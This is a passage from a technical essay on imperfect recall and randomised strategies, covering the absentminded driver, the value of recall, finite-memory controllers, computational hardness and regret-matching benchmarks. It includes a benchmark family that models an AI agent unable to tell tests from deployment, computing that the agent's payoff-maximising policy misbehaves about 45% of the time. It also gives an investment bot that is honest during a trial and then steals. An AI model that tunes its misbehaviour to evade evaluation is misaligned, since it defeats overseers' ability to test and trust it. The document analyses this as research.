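Some training methods nevertheless encourage randomness at every observation by rewarding a program for unpredictable choices. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies learned this way can do arbitrarily worse in new situations than the best policy. They argue that the right amount of randomness depends on what the program is unsure of. A program that solves mazes might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in unfamiliar ones, where acting deterministically would risk repeating the same mistake.

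Ghosh and colleagues' own method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreement between them. It then combines them by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives each action and scaling the results to total 1. The combined policy therefore tends to be more random where the four still disagree. In 2021 they compared LEEP with PPO, a standard algorithm, to which they added a general reward for randomness. In each of four video games, both programs trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. LEEP did better in three games, including one set in a maze, and about equally well in the fourth. When the maze game had only 50 training levels, PPO got worse at new mazes as training went on and finished below the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not decline in this way.

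## How much does randomising recover, and can memory replace it?

Randomising usually makes up for only part of what an absentminded agent loses. The driver gets 1 with his best fixed rule, 4/3 if he continues with the best probability at each exit, and 4 if he can tell the exits apart. So randomising gains him 1/3, which is one ninth of the 3 he would gain by telling the exits apart. The share is very different in other problems from the earlier sections.

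| Problem | Best fixed rule | Best randomised rule | With perfect recall | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-nature game | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Three visits, with 10 for leaving on the third | 1 | 1.83 | 10 | 9% |
| Driver | 1 | 1.33 | 4 | 11% |
| Highway with payoffs of 2, 100 and 1 | 2 | 26.25 | 100 | 25% |
| Search for one donor among ten candidates | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 | 61% |

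The donor search does best because the order of the examinations doesn't matter. On the highways, the agent has to take particular actions in a particular order, and independent draws produce that order only by chance.

### The value of recall

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the gap that remains after randomising. They define the value of recall as the agent's best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by its best expected payoff without it. For the driver, this is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

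Perfect recall here restores only what the agent once knew, so it splits an information set only where the agent's past experiences differ. The walker in the windowless hall never saw the weather, so her value of recall is 1, even though a window would help her. Berker and colleagues concede that the distinction between forgetting and never having known is not entirely firm. If the tree included an earlier moment when she saw the weather but could not act on it, the same ignorance in the hall would count as forgetting, and her value of recall would be above 1.

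The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 1 to each of the driver's payoffs changes none of his decisions, but it lowers his value of recall from 3 to 15/7, or about 2.1. The ratio is easiest to interpret when the payoff is a probability of success, which has a natural zero. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the shares in the table.

An agent acting alone can never lose by gaining recall, since it can ignore what it remembers. When there are other players, gaining recall can hurt the agent because they may respond to it. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can entrust money to an investment bot after a free trial. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over behaves honestly, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial, and so Alice trusts it. A bot with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial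 and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both are worse off than if the bot lacked recall.

### How likely can an end point be?

For trees without chance moves, the value of recall has a simple upper limit. It depends on the highest probability with which an agent can reach a given end point when that is its only goal.

Suppose the path to an end point z visits some information set n times and takes each action a on n(a) of those visits. If the agent takes a with probability b(a) on each visit, the probability that it gets all n actions right is the product of b(a)ⁿ⁽ᵃ⁾ over all actions a. The natural choice is to match the proportions on the path by setting b(a) = n(a)/n. Berker and colleagues define the absentmindedness coefficient of z, written α(z), as the probability of reaching z when the agent makes this choice at every information set that the path visits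 more than once. At an information set that the path visits only once, the agent takes the required action.

The driver gets home by continuing once and exiting once, so α = ½ × ½ = ¼. Reaching the motel requires continuing both times, so α = 1.

No behavioural strategy can do better than α(z). Let f(a) be the proportion n(a)/n, and let b be any other choice of probabilities. A weighted geometric average is never greater than the corresponding arithmetic average, so the product of the terms (b(a)/f(a))ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ is at most the sum of the terms f(a) × b(a)/f(a). That sum is the total of the b(a), which is at most 1. Raising the product to the power n shows that the probability under b is at most the probability under f. The same argument applies to each information set separately.

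With perfect recall and no chance moves, the agent can go straight to the end point with the highest payoff. Call this end point z*. Without recall, it can aim at any end point z and collect at least α(z) times its payoff, provided that no payoff is negative. Therefore

value of recall ≤ (payoff at z*) / (largest α(z) × payoff at z) ≤ 1/α(z*).

For the driver, aiming at home is worth ¼ × 4 = 1 and aiming at the motel is worth 1 × 1 = 1, so the limit on his value of recall is 4. The actual value is only 3, because a driver who aims at home sometimes ends up at the motel, which also has a payoff. If home were the only place with a payoff, the value of recall would be exactly 4.

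As long as no payoff in the driver's tree is negative, his best randomised rule gets at least a quarter of what he would get with perfect recall, whereas his best fixed rule may get nothing.

### Getting the order right

The guarantee weakens as the path gets longer. In an example from Berker and colleagues, an agent whose memory is wiped after every move must play L for the first half of n rounds and R for the second half. Any mistake ends the game with a payoff of 0. The agent needs both actions equally often, so it should toss a fair coin in each round, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With perfect recall it would always succeed, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ.

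A driver who has to leave at exit k does much better. His path continues k − 1 times and exits once, so he should exit with probability 1/k each time. His chance of getting home is then

((k − 1)/k)ᵏ⁻¹ × 1/k.

As k grows, the first factor approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, so the chance is close to 1/(ek).

| Decisions on the path | L for half the rounds, then R | Continue until the last exit |
|---|---|---|
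| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 9.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 26 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 53 |

The difference comes from the number of possible orders. Five Ls and five Rs can be arranged in 252 orders, only one of which wins, whereas a single exit among ten decisions can occur in only ten places. Random draws can make the agent take each action about as often as it should, but they cannot ensure that the actions come in the right order.

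### What chance moves add

Without absentmindedness or chance moves, recall doesn't raise the agent's best expected payoff, as in the password example. With chance moves, forgetting can lower that payoff even if the agent is not absentminded. Berker and colleagues describe an agent that sees which of n actions chance has picked and has to copy it twice. By the second time, it has forgotten what it saw. Forgetting lowers its best expected payoff from 1 to 1/n, and randomising doesn't help.

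For a single chance move with n outcomes, the value of recall without absentmindedness is at most n. A forgetful agent can always plan for the outcome that contributes most to the expected payoff under perfect recall, and that outcome contributes at least 1/n of the total. If more chance moves follow, the limit is a number β that Berker and colleagues calculate by working backwards through the tree. For a coin toss followed by a die roll, β is 12.

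When a tree has both chance moves and absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most β divided by the smallest α(z). Suppose chance picks one of two codes, LR or XY. The agent reads the code but then forgets it, and has to type it on a keypad with the four keys L, R, X and Y without remembering whether it has already typed the first letter. With perfect recall it always succeeds. Without it, the agent's best strategy is to pick one code and flip a fair coin at each keypress to choose between that code's two letters, which succeeds with probability ½ × ¼ = 1/8. The value of recall is therefore 8, which equals the upper bound of 2 ÷ ¼.

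### A bit or a clock in place of a coin

A single bit of memory solves the driver's problem. He sets it to 0 in the bar, changes it to 1 when he passes an exit, and leaves the highway if it is already 1 when he reaches an exit. He then gets 4 every time without randomising. A clock would work equally well if he could tell from the time whether he was due at the first or the second exit. He could then even use a list written in the bar, because he would know which line to read.

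Longer highways need more memory, but the amount grows slowly. A driver who lives at the seventeenth exit has to count to 17, which takes five bits. If he has fewer bits, he can combine them with a random device. With one bit that flips at every exit, he can tell odd exits from even ones and consider leaving only at the odd ones. His home is the ninth odd exit, so he should leave at each odd exit with probability 1/9.

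| Memory | Exits at which he considers leaving | Chance of getting home |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 17 | 2.2% |
| 1 bit | Every second exit | 4.3% |
| 2 bits | Every fourth exit | 8.2% |
| 3 bits | Every eighth exit | 14.8% |
| 4 bits | The 1st and the 17th | 25% |
| 5 bits | The 17th | 100% |

Up to four bits, each extra bit nearly doubles his chance of getting home, but he would never get there without the random device. Other ways of combining memory with the device can do better still. With four bits, he could use it to slow his count down, adding 1 at each exit with probability 16/17 and leaving when he makes the sixteenth addition, which gets him home 36% of the time.

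In larger trees, an agent with limited memory must also choose which situations to tell apart. Berker and colleagues prove that finding the best way to split a given number of information sets is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem is still NP-hard for a planner who can look up the best payoff of any tree.

### Periodic policies

A controller with a clock that repeats every L steps can, without randomising, follow a periodic policy, which uses a different rule at each of the L clock readings. In the corridor with the reversed cell, a controller that alternates between "right" and "left" takes three steps to get from the left cell to the goal, compared with an average of 11.7 for the best random memoryless policy.

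Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, tested how much a controller gains from a clock that repeats after a given number of steps. The controller moves along an endless row of cells, some of which look alike. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves it to the next cell, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that always knew its position would get a total discounted reward of 10. They searched every deterministic policy with a period of up to ten steps.

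| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total reward | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period can do worse than a shorter one. A policy that repeats every three steps also repeats every six, so the best policy with a period of 6 must do at least as well as the best with a period of 3, but the best with a period of 4 need not. No periodic policy reaches 10 in this example, because the cells that require the rarer action get further and further apart, so the correct sequence of actions never repeats.

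A clock helps most when the agent can predict where it will be at each time. Random failures can disrupt the timing, though this may do little harm. If one move in ten fails at random in the corridor, the alternating controller takes 4.3 steps on average instead of three, and the randomising controller takes 13.

Periodic policies also suit the common learning programs that always settle on the action with the highest estimated value, because such a program can learn a different action for each reading of the clock. Sinha and colleagues propose a method that keeps a separate table of estimated values for each reading and updates each table using the estimates for the next one. They prove that the tables converge, but the resulting policy depends on how the program explored while learning, so it may not be the best one with that period.

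A clock is a form of memory, since counting n steps takes about log₂ n bits. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, warn that theorists get absurd results when they don't count the clock as memory. For example, a controller with a clock and only three memory states can watch an endless series of coin tosses and determine which of two biases the coin has with an arbitrarily small chance of error, but nearly all the memory it uses is in the clock.

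### Random updates of a small memory

If the agent has to use some of its memory to keep track of time, the same coin problem shows how randomising can help when memory is small. A finite-state controller has m memory states, a rule for moving between them after each observation, and a rule for acting in each. The coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. The controller observes the tosses one at a time and guesses the bias after each.

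Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest possible long-run probability of error. Let p and q be the two possible probabilities of heads, with p greater than q. If both are equally likely at the start, the answer is

1 / (1 + γ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ᐟ²), where γ = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

For the 60% and 40% coins, this limit is 1/(1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹). In general, no controller reaches the limit, and those that come close update their memory at random.

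The random updates keep the controller out of the states where its guess is least reliable. A plain counter has its memory states in a row, and moves up one after heads and down one after tails. If the coin favours heads, the counter spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below, but it also spends much of its time near the middle, where its guess is little better than chance. Hellman and Cover's controller moves the same way, except that when a toss points inwards from an end state, it usually stays there and leaves only on rare, randomly chosen occasions. It therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends, and 1.5ᵐ⁻¹ times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one. Making these exits rarer brings it closer to the limit, but it then takes longer to settle down.

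| Memory states | Plain counter: probability of error | Limit for random updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 31% | 23% |
| 8 | 16% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 0.23% |

Random guesses, by contrast, would not help. A guess affects only whether the controller is right at that moment, so its payoff is linear in the guessing probabilities and some fixed guess is best in each memory state. Updates are different because they affect which memory states the controller will be in later. The controller is absentminded about its updates because it keeps returning to the same memory state without knowing how often it has been there.

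### How much memory can randomness save?

Hellman and Cover (1971) prove in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that there is no limit to how much memory randomising can save. For every finite number of memory states m and every δ > 0, there is a problem of this kind in which every deterministic controller with m states errs with probability at least ½ − δ, while the best randomised controller with only two states errs with probability at most δ.

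For example, suppose a fault alarm's sensor gives a warning signal once in 10,000 readings if a machine is broken and once in 100 million if it is sound. The controller has one bit of memory, which sets whether a light is on or off. It turns the light on at every warning signal and, at every other reading, turns it off with probability one in a million. Without another signal, the light stays on for about a million readings on average. If the machine is broken, signals come much more often than that, so the light is on 99% of the time. If the machine is sound, they come much less often, and the light is on only 1% of the time.

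The random draw serves as a timer. A deterministic controller could achieve the same error rate by turning the light off after about 40,000 readings without a signal, but it would need 16 bits to count them. With only a few memory states, it could hardly distinguish a broken machine from a working one, because both produce long stretches of only ordinary readings.

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that a fixed amount of extra memory can replace randomisation. For every such problem there is a fixed number b such that, for any B, the best deterministic controller with B + b bits has a lower probability of error than the best randomised one with B bits. For the 60% and 40% coins, one extra bit is enough, because a plain counter with twice as many states has a probability of error below the lower limit for random updates.

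The two theorems are compatible because the 1971 theorem fixes the memory and allows the problem to be as awkward as necessary, while the 1972 theorem fixes the problem and allows the memory to grow until b bits are a negligible part of the total. For an awkward problem, b can still be very large. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, trace the difference to rare moves. A deterministic controller can move between states only in response to a coin toss, so none of its moves can be less likely than the rarer side of the coin, whereas a randomised controller can make a move arbitrarily rare.

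Randomising helps little on some tasks. If the controller has to estimate the coin's bias instead of choosing between two values, its average squared error falls in proportion to 1/S for a memory of S states, whether or not it randomises. *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022) proves this for deterministic controllers, which therefore match randomised ones up to a constant factor.

### Simple plans in a predictable world

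An agent with a small memory can do better by randomising even if nothing in the world is uncertain. In *Randomization and simplification in dynamic decision-making*, Kalai and Solan (2003) show that when a decision maker is restricted to simple plans, a random plan can be strictly better than every deterministic one. This can happen even in a deterministic environment where the decision maker's choices affect neither the signals it receives nor how the environment develops.

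For example, suppose a heater should be on for ten hours and then off for ten, and its controller has one bit of memory and no clock. The controller scores 1 for every hour the heater is correctly on or off. If it never switches the heater off, it scores 10. If it switches the heater off after the first hour and leaves it off, it scores 11, which is the most a deterministic controller can get. But if it switches the heater off with probability ⅛ after each hour, and then leaves it off, it scores about 14.3 on average. A controller that could count the hours would score 20.

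The controller's action is still a fixed function of its memory, and only the memory update is random. In their working paper *Randomization and Simplification*, Kalai and Solan make the similar point that an agent can still choose its action in each period deterministically when its choices do not affect future payoffs.

### When is a random device cheaper than memory?

An ideal random device is worth 1/3 to the driver, and one bit of memory is worth 3. If both have a price, he should choose the random device only if it costs less than 1/3 and the bit costs at least 8/3 more. Once he has the bit, the random device adds nothing. Memory is usually the better choice when a task needs a short exact sequence, because log₂ n bits are enough to count n steps, while random draws rarely produce the right order.

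A random device is more attractive when the agent has to wait a long time for something to happen and does not need to time its response exactly, as with the fault alarm. It may also be the only option, as when privacy rules forbid the memory that a donor search would need, or when ten copies choose at the same moment and so have no earlier choices to remember.

Producing random numbers can itself take memory. Hellman reports that one of the main objections to randomised controllers is that a general-purpose computer has no natural source of randomness and would have to use part of its memory to generate it. In his view, a computer designer should count memory in bits, and by that measure a deterministic controller loses little compared with a randomised one. He adds that his own deterministic controllers do not set aside memory for imitating random numbers, and that doing so seems far from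 optimal.

A controller might instead get its randomness from the data. If it tosses the coin it is studying twice, heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, whatever the coin's bias, so when the two tosses differ it can use their order as a fair toss. But Berg and colleagues point out that it then has to store the result, which uses memory.

Even with an unlimited supply of fair coin tosses, a controller needs some memory to produce rare events. To turn off the light in the fault alarm about once in a million readings, it could toss a coin up to 20 times after each reading and act only if every toss came up heads. Counting the heads would take five bits of memory, which is more than the single bit in the original design but much less than the 16 bits needed for the timer.

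## How is the best randomised strategy found?

An agent finds its best randomised strategy by maximising a polynomial in its action probabilities. For the driver, this takes one line of algebra. For larger trees, no known method is sure to finish in a reasonable time, so researchers often settle for a first-order optimal strategy, which no small change improves to first order.

### From a tree to a polynomial

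The polynomial is the sum of the payoffs at all the end points, each multiplied by the probabilities of every chance move and action on its path. Repeated visits to an information set can raise the polynomial's degree, as with the driver's p².

For example, if l, r, x and y are the probabilities of the actions L, R, X and Y, the expected payoff in the three-action tree of Tewolde and colleagues is

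5lrx + ry.

The best strategy is to choose between L and R with a fair coin and always choose X, which gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The agent therefore randomises at only one of its two information sets, the one it may visit twice. More generally, when searching for the best strategy, the agent can consider only strategies that always choose the same action at any information set it cannot visit twice in one play.

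### From a polynomial to a tree

The conversion also works in reverse. Gimbert and colleagues show how to build a decision tree for any polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. One of their examples, with the variables renamed s and t, is

3s² + 5st − 8t² − 1.

The tree has two information sets. The agent goes left with probability s at the first and with probability t at the second.

1. Chance picks one of the four terms, each with probability ¼.
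2. The branch for a term has one decision point for each variable in it. The branch for 3s² has two points in the first information set, the branch for 5st has one in each, the branch for −8t² has two in the second, and the branch for −1 has none.
3. Going right at any decision point ends the game with a payoff of 0. Going left leads to the next point, or to the end of the branch.
4. The payoff at the end of each branch is four times the term's coefficient, which makes up for the ¼ in the first step. The four payoffs are 12, 20, −32 and −4.

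The expected payoff is ¼(12s² + 20st − 32t² − 4), which is the original polynomial. This payoff never falls as s rises, so the agent should set s = 1. The best t is then 5/16, which gives an expected payoff of about 2.78, compared with 2 for the best pure strategy. The agent is absentminded at both information sets but needs to randomise only at the second.

Tewolde and colleagues extend the construction to information sets with more than two actions, where the probabilities of the actions at each set must add up to 1. Finding an agent's best strategy is therefore the same problem as maximising a polynomial over such probabilities, so a fast method for one would also solve the other quickly.

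### Why the best strategy can be hard to find

An agent with perfect recall can find its best strategy efficiently by working backwards from the end points of its decision tree. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard even if the tree has only one information set.

Suppose a host invites two guests, one at a time, and forgets the first invitation before making the second. The payoff is 1 if the guests are two different people who know each other. The host's only decision is the probability of choosing each person for an invitation.

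Suppose that Ann and Ben don't know each other and both have a positive probability of being drawn. The formula for the expected payoff has no term containing the product of their probabilities or the square of either, so the payoff changes linearly as the host shifts probability from one to the other. The host can therefore move all of their combined probability to one of them without lowering the payoff. Repeating this for other pairs of strangers leaves a group of m people who all know each other. The evening then fails only if the host draws the same person twice, and the chance of that is lowest, at 1/m, when the host chooses uniformly. So the best plan is to find the largest group of mutual acquaintances and choose uniformly within it. With a group of four, the host succeeds 75% of the time.

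Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, so finding the host's best strategy must be NP-hard too. Even a close approximation would be hard to find. The best success rate is 96.67% if the largest group has 30 members and 96.77% if it has 31, so anyone who could calculate that rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point could tell which size the largest group was.

Finding the best strategy can be hard even without absentmindedness. Suppose there is a set of yes-or-no questions and a list of conditions on the answers, such as "yes to A, or yes to B, or no to C". Chance picks one condition, and the agent answers its three questions in turn, seeing only the current question. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. Each question is an information set, so the agent has to answer A the same way whichever condition chance picked. It can be sure of winning only if one set of answers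 satisfies every condition, and finding out whether such a set exists is another famous NP-hard problem.

No question comes up twice in a run, so some pure strategy is optimal here, but with 50 questions there are about 10¹⁵ pure strategies. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every answer wins seven times in eight, since only one of the eight possible combinations of answers fails. Doing better can be hard. Tewolde and colleagues state that for any fixed ε below ⅛, it is NP-hard to distinguish trees in which the agent can reach a given payoff from trees in which every strategy falls short of it by at least ε.

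With absentmindedness, finding the exact optimum may be harder still. Gimbert and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can get an expected payoff of at least 0 is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that amount to checking whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. "Complete" means that an efficient method for the agent's problem would solve every other problem in the class efficiently, including every problem in NP.

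The proof turns equations into payoffs. For the equation 2s² = 1, it uses a tree with an expected payoff of −(2s² − 1)². This is never above 0, and it equals 0 only if s = 1/√2, or about 0.71. For several equations, the payoff is minus the sum of such squares, so the agent can get 0 exactly when the equations have a common solution.

In NP, a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. A pure strategy can serve as such a proof, because it is short to write down and its payoff is easy to calculate. An absentminded agent's best probabilities may instead be irrational, like the 2 − √2 of the controller in the corridor. Tewolde and colleagues give a tree with the expected payoff

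x + x² − (16/3)x⁶,

which is highest at x ≈ 0.584. No formula made up of ordinary arithmetic and roots gives this number exactly. However, they also show that the problem is back in NP if the answer may be wrong by a tiny amount. Rounding a probability usually costs an agent very little, so the extra difficulty matters mainly for exact answers.

### Forgetting only one's own actions

Agents with A-loss recall can find their best strategy efficiently. A-loss recall requires that the agent is not absentminded and that everything it forgets follows from forgetting its own actions. To test a tree, we compare the agent's experiences on the way to each pair of points in the same information set. If they differ, the first difference must be between two actions the agent took at the same earlier information set. The password example passes this test, but the match-nature game fails because the first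 difference is in what the agent saw of the chance move.

Such trees are easy because an agent that follows a pure strategy can work out what it did. Its plan fixes a single action at the information set where two experiences first differ, so at most one of them fits the plan. The agent can therefore find its best plan by working backwards, as if it had perfect recall. In each information set, it then takes the action that this plan prescribes for the one experience that fits. Forgetting doesn't lower its payoff as long as it remembers the plan.

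In a 2025 paper, Gimbert and colleagues extend the method to some trees that fail the test. In one of their matching games for Alice and Bob, Alice can tell a roll of 2 from the other rolls, and Bob then chooses without seeing anything. Treated as one agent, the team forgets what Alice saw. But neither player sees the other's choice, so letting Bob choose first changes no payoff. The team then forgets only Bob's action, which gives it A-loss recall. Gimbert and colleagues can test efficiently whether reordering the moves will produce A-loss recall.

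They also prove that every tree without absentmindedness has an equivalent tree with A-loss recall. The new tree may be exponentially larger, as expected, since otherwise the conversion would give an efficient method for solving an NP-hard problem.

### Settling for a first-order optimal strategy

When the best strategy is too hard to find, the agent can look for a first-order optimal one. An action's slope is the rate at which the expected payoff would rise with that action's probability if all other probabilities stayed fixed. A strategy is first-order optimal if, at every information set, all the actions it uses have the same slope and no unused action has a higher one.

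If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, his expected payoff is 4ce + c². Its slope is 4e + 2c in c and 4c in e. These are equal when c = 2e, so c = ⅔, the probability found earlier. Neither pure strategy passes the test, because in each case shifting a little probability to the other action would raise his expected payoff.

The three-action tree has several first-order optimal strategies, and they differ greatly in value.

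| Strategy | Expected payoff | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Always C, always X | 0 | A small shift from C to both L and R |
| Always R, always Y | 1 | Only a large change at both information sets |
| L or R by a fair coin, always X | 1.25 | Nothing |

In the first row, every slope is zero. Moving a small probability ε from C to L and R in equal parts raises the expected payoff by only 5ε²/4, which a first-order test cannot detect. In the second row, the agent can do better only if it chooses L at least 28% of the time, and X as well.

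Tewolde and colleagues show that a strategy is first-order optimal exactly when the agent has no reason to depart from it on a single visit, if it evaluates the departure in a particular way. They prove that finding such a strategy to very high precision is at least as hard as any problem in a class called CLS, or continuous local search. In these problems, a search by small improvements always succeeds eventually but may take a very long time. The result holds even without absentmindedness, and also for trees with a single information set and no chance moves.

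The problem is CLS-complete if we can easily calculate a minimum for how often the agent visits each information set it can reach. The driver, for instance, always visits at least one exit. Without such a minimum, an agent might reach some information set only once in a million runs. A bad choice there would hardly affect its overall payoff, so a search could end on a strategy that makes a serious mistake in that set.

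A problem in CLS cannot be NP-hard unless NP has a property that most researchers doubt. First-order optimal strategies are therefore probably easier to find than the best strategy, and finding them to moderate precision is manageable. Each extra decimal place multiplies the upper bound on the number of steps by a fixed factor, so six places may be practical when a hundred are not. But finding the best first-order optimal strategy is NP-hard, because the ex ante optimal strategy is always one of them.

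### Gradients and regrets

Gradient methods start from some strategy and repeatedly move its probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. For the driver, each step adds the slope 4 − 6p, multiplied by a step size, to his probability of continuing. With a step size of 0.1, he goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.64 and 0.656, and approaches ⅔. With a step size of 1, he overshoots to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, so the user has to find a suitable step size.

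Regret matching, which has no step size, keeps a score called the regret for each action at each information set. In each round, it calculates the slope for every action and the average of these slopes, weighted by the current probabilities. It then adds to each action's score its slope minus this average. The new probabilities are proportional to the positive scores. A variant called RM+ also resets negative scores to zero after each round. The table shows RM+ applied to the driver's problem, starting with each action at probability 1/2.

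| Round | Probability of continuing | Slope for continuing | Slope for exiting | New score for continuing | New score for exiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

In the first round, for example, the average slope is 2.5. The score for continuing rises by 0.5, while the score for exiting falls by 0.5 and goes back to zero, so the driver continues for certain in round 2. The probability of continuing swings widely at first, but the swings shrink as the scores build up, and by round 6 the probability is 0.666.

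### A test on 61 problems

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for decision problems with imperfect recall and used it to compare eight methods. The benchmark has 61 problems in three families, with trees of 86 to about 23 million nodes. In one family, which includes the Battleship game, an agent searches for suitable candidates but forgets its misses. Another family consists of randomly generated trees.

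The third family models an AI agent that cannot tell a test from real use. In a simple case, a developer tests the agent up to twice, running each test with probability ⅘ and deploying the agent if it decides not to test again. If the agent misbehaves in a test, it gets 0 and the run ends. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If g is its probability of behaving well,

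expected payoff = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The first bracket is the chance of reaching deployment. The agent does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving gives it 2. That strategy is also first-order optimal, because a slight increase in g lowers the payoff. However, the payoff begins to rise once g passes about 0.02, so a gradual search from a random starting point would rarely get stuck at always misbehaving.

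One of the eight methods is Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum, up to a small tolerance, if it finishes. The other seven, three gradient methods and four forms of regret matching, search for first-order optimal strategies. The "optimistic" and "predictive" versions also use the last round's slopes to forecast the next round's. Each method had four hours per problem, or twelve hours for three of the largest problems. The seven methods other than Gurobi each ran from 12 random starting points for at most 6,000 rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues report the median result.

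| Method | Finished | Reached the best value that any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient method) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi counts as "finished" only once it has established that no better strategy exists. The others have to meet a weaker requirement, which is to come very close to passing the first-order test. Gurobi did not finish on any test-and-deployment problem with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on any other problem with more than about 20,000.

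The regret-matching methods reached the best value most often, even though the gradient methods had the advantage of being tuned for each problem. Tewolde and colleagues tried four step sizes for each of the two simpler gradient methods and 27 settings for AMSGrad, and reported only the best setting for each problem. Regret matching could also be much faster. On a test-and-deployment problem with four million nodes, RM+ reached the same value as gradient descent in 7 minutes instead of 45.

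Which method works best depends on the problem family. On the test-and-deployment problems, all seven first-order methods found equally good strategies. Regret matching did best on the large searches, while AMSGrad often found the highest value on the random trees.

The first-order methods also found an optimal strategy on many, but not all, of the small problems that Gurobi solved. On a random tree with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi took nearly two hours to find a strategy worth 1.00, while the other methods stopped within seconds at 0.97 or less. Nobody knows the optimum for most of the larger problems, so the best value in the table may not be the best possible.

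Regret matching had long been used in two-player games such as poker, but there was little theory explaining why it should work on these problems. Tewolde and colleagues report that Anagnostides and colleagues have since proved, in an ICLR 2026 paper, that a version of RM+ always converges to an approximately first-order optimal strategy, whereas plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

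This guarantee does not extend to the best strategy. Suppose an agent must play L twice and then R twice, for a payoff of 16. If it plays L with probability s, its expected payoff is 16s²(1 − s)², which is highest at s = ½. Starting from s = 0.4, regret matching jumps to s = 1 in the second round. The payoff there is 0, but so are all the slopes, so the method stays there. Gradient descent with a suitable step size would reach ½. Tewolde and colleagues also give an example in which gradient descent gets stuck and regret matching finds the optimum.

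Both kinds of method can fail on the same problem. In an example from another family in Tewolde and colleagues, the expected payoff is 10(s¹⁰ − 0.1)², which falls as s rises from 0 to about 0.79 and then climbs to 8.1 at s = 1. From any starting point below 0.79, both methods move to s = 0, where the payoff is only 0.1. With a random starting point, this happens about four times in five. Trying several starting points and keeping the best result would help, as would comparing the two pure strategies, since one of them is optimal here.

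## Should the agent keep to its randomised plan when the moment to act comes?

The driver's best plan, made in the bar, is to continue with probability ⅔ at each exit. When he reaches an exit, he learns nothing unexpected, because he knew he would reach at least one. But a natural calculation at that point implies that he should change the plan. Most of the theorists who replied to Piccione and Rubinstein think he should keep to the plan, though for different reasons, and a few defend changing it.

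### The driver reconsiders

Piccione and Rubinstein first consider a driver without a random device, whose best plan is always to continue, for a payoff of 1. Under that plan he passes both exits every night, so when he is at one of them he gives each a probability of ½. Leaving now then has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the payoff of the plan. But if he leaves whenever he comes to an exit, he never reaches the second one, so he must be at the first exit now and should continue, which returns him to the original plan and restarts the same reasoning.

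A random device does not end the conflict. Over 900 nights with the ⅔ plan, the driver comes to the first exit 900 times and to the second 600 times. When he is at an exit, it is the first in 900 cases out of 1,500, so he gives the first exit a probability of 3/5. Suppose he now picks a new probability p of continuing, for this exit and any later one. From the first exit this is worth 4p − 3p², as in the bar. From the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Therefore

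expected payoff = ⅗(4p − 3p²) + ⅖(4 − 3p) = (8 + 6p − 9p²)/5.

Keeping p at ⅔ gives 8/5, but the formula reaches its maximum of 9/5 at p = ⅓. Leaving now looks more attractive than it did in the bar because the driver may already have passed the first exit.

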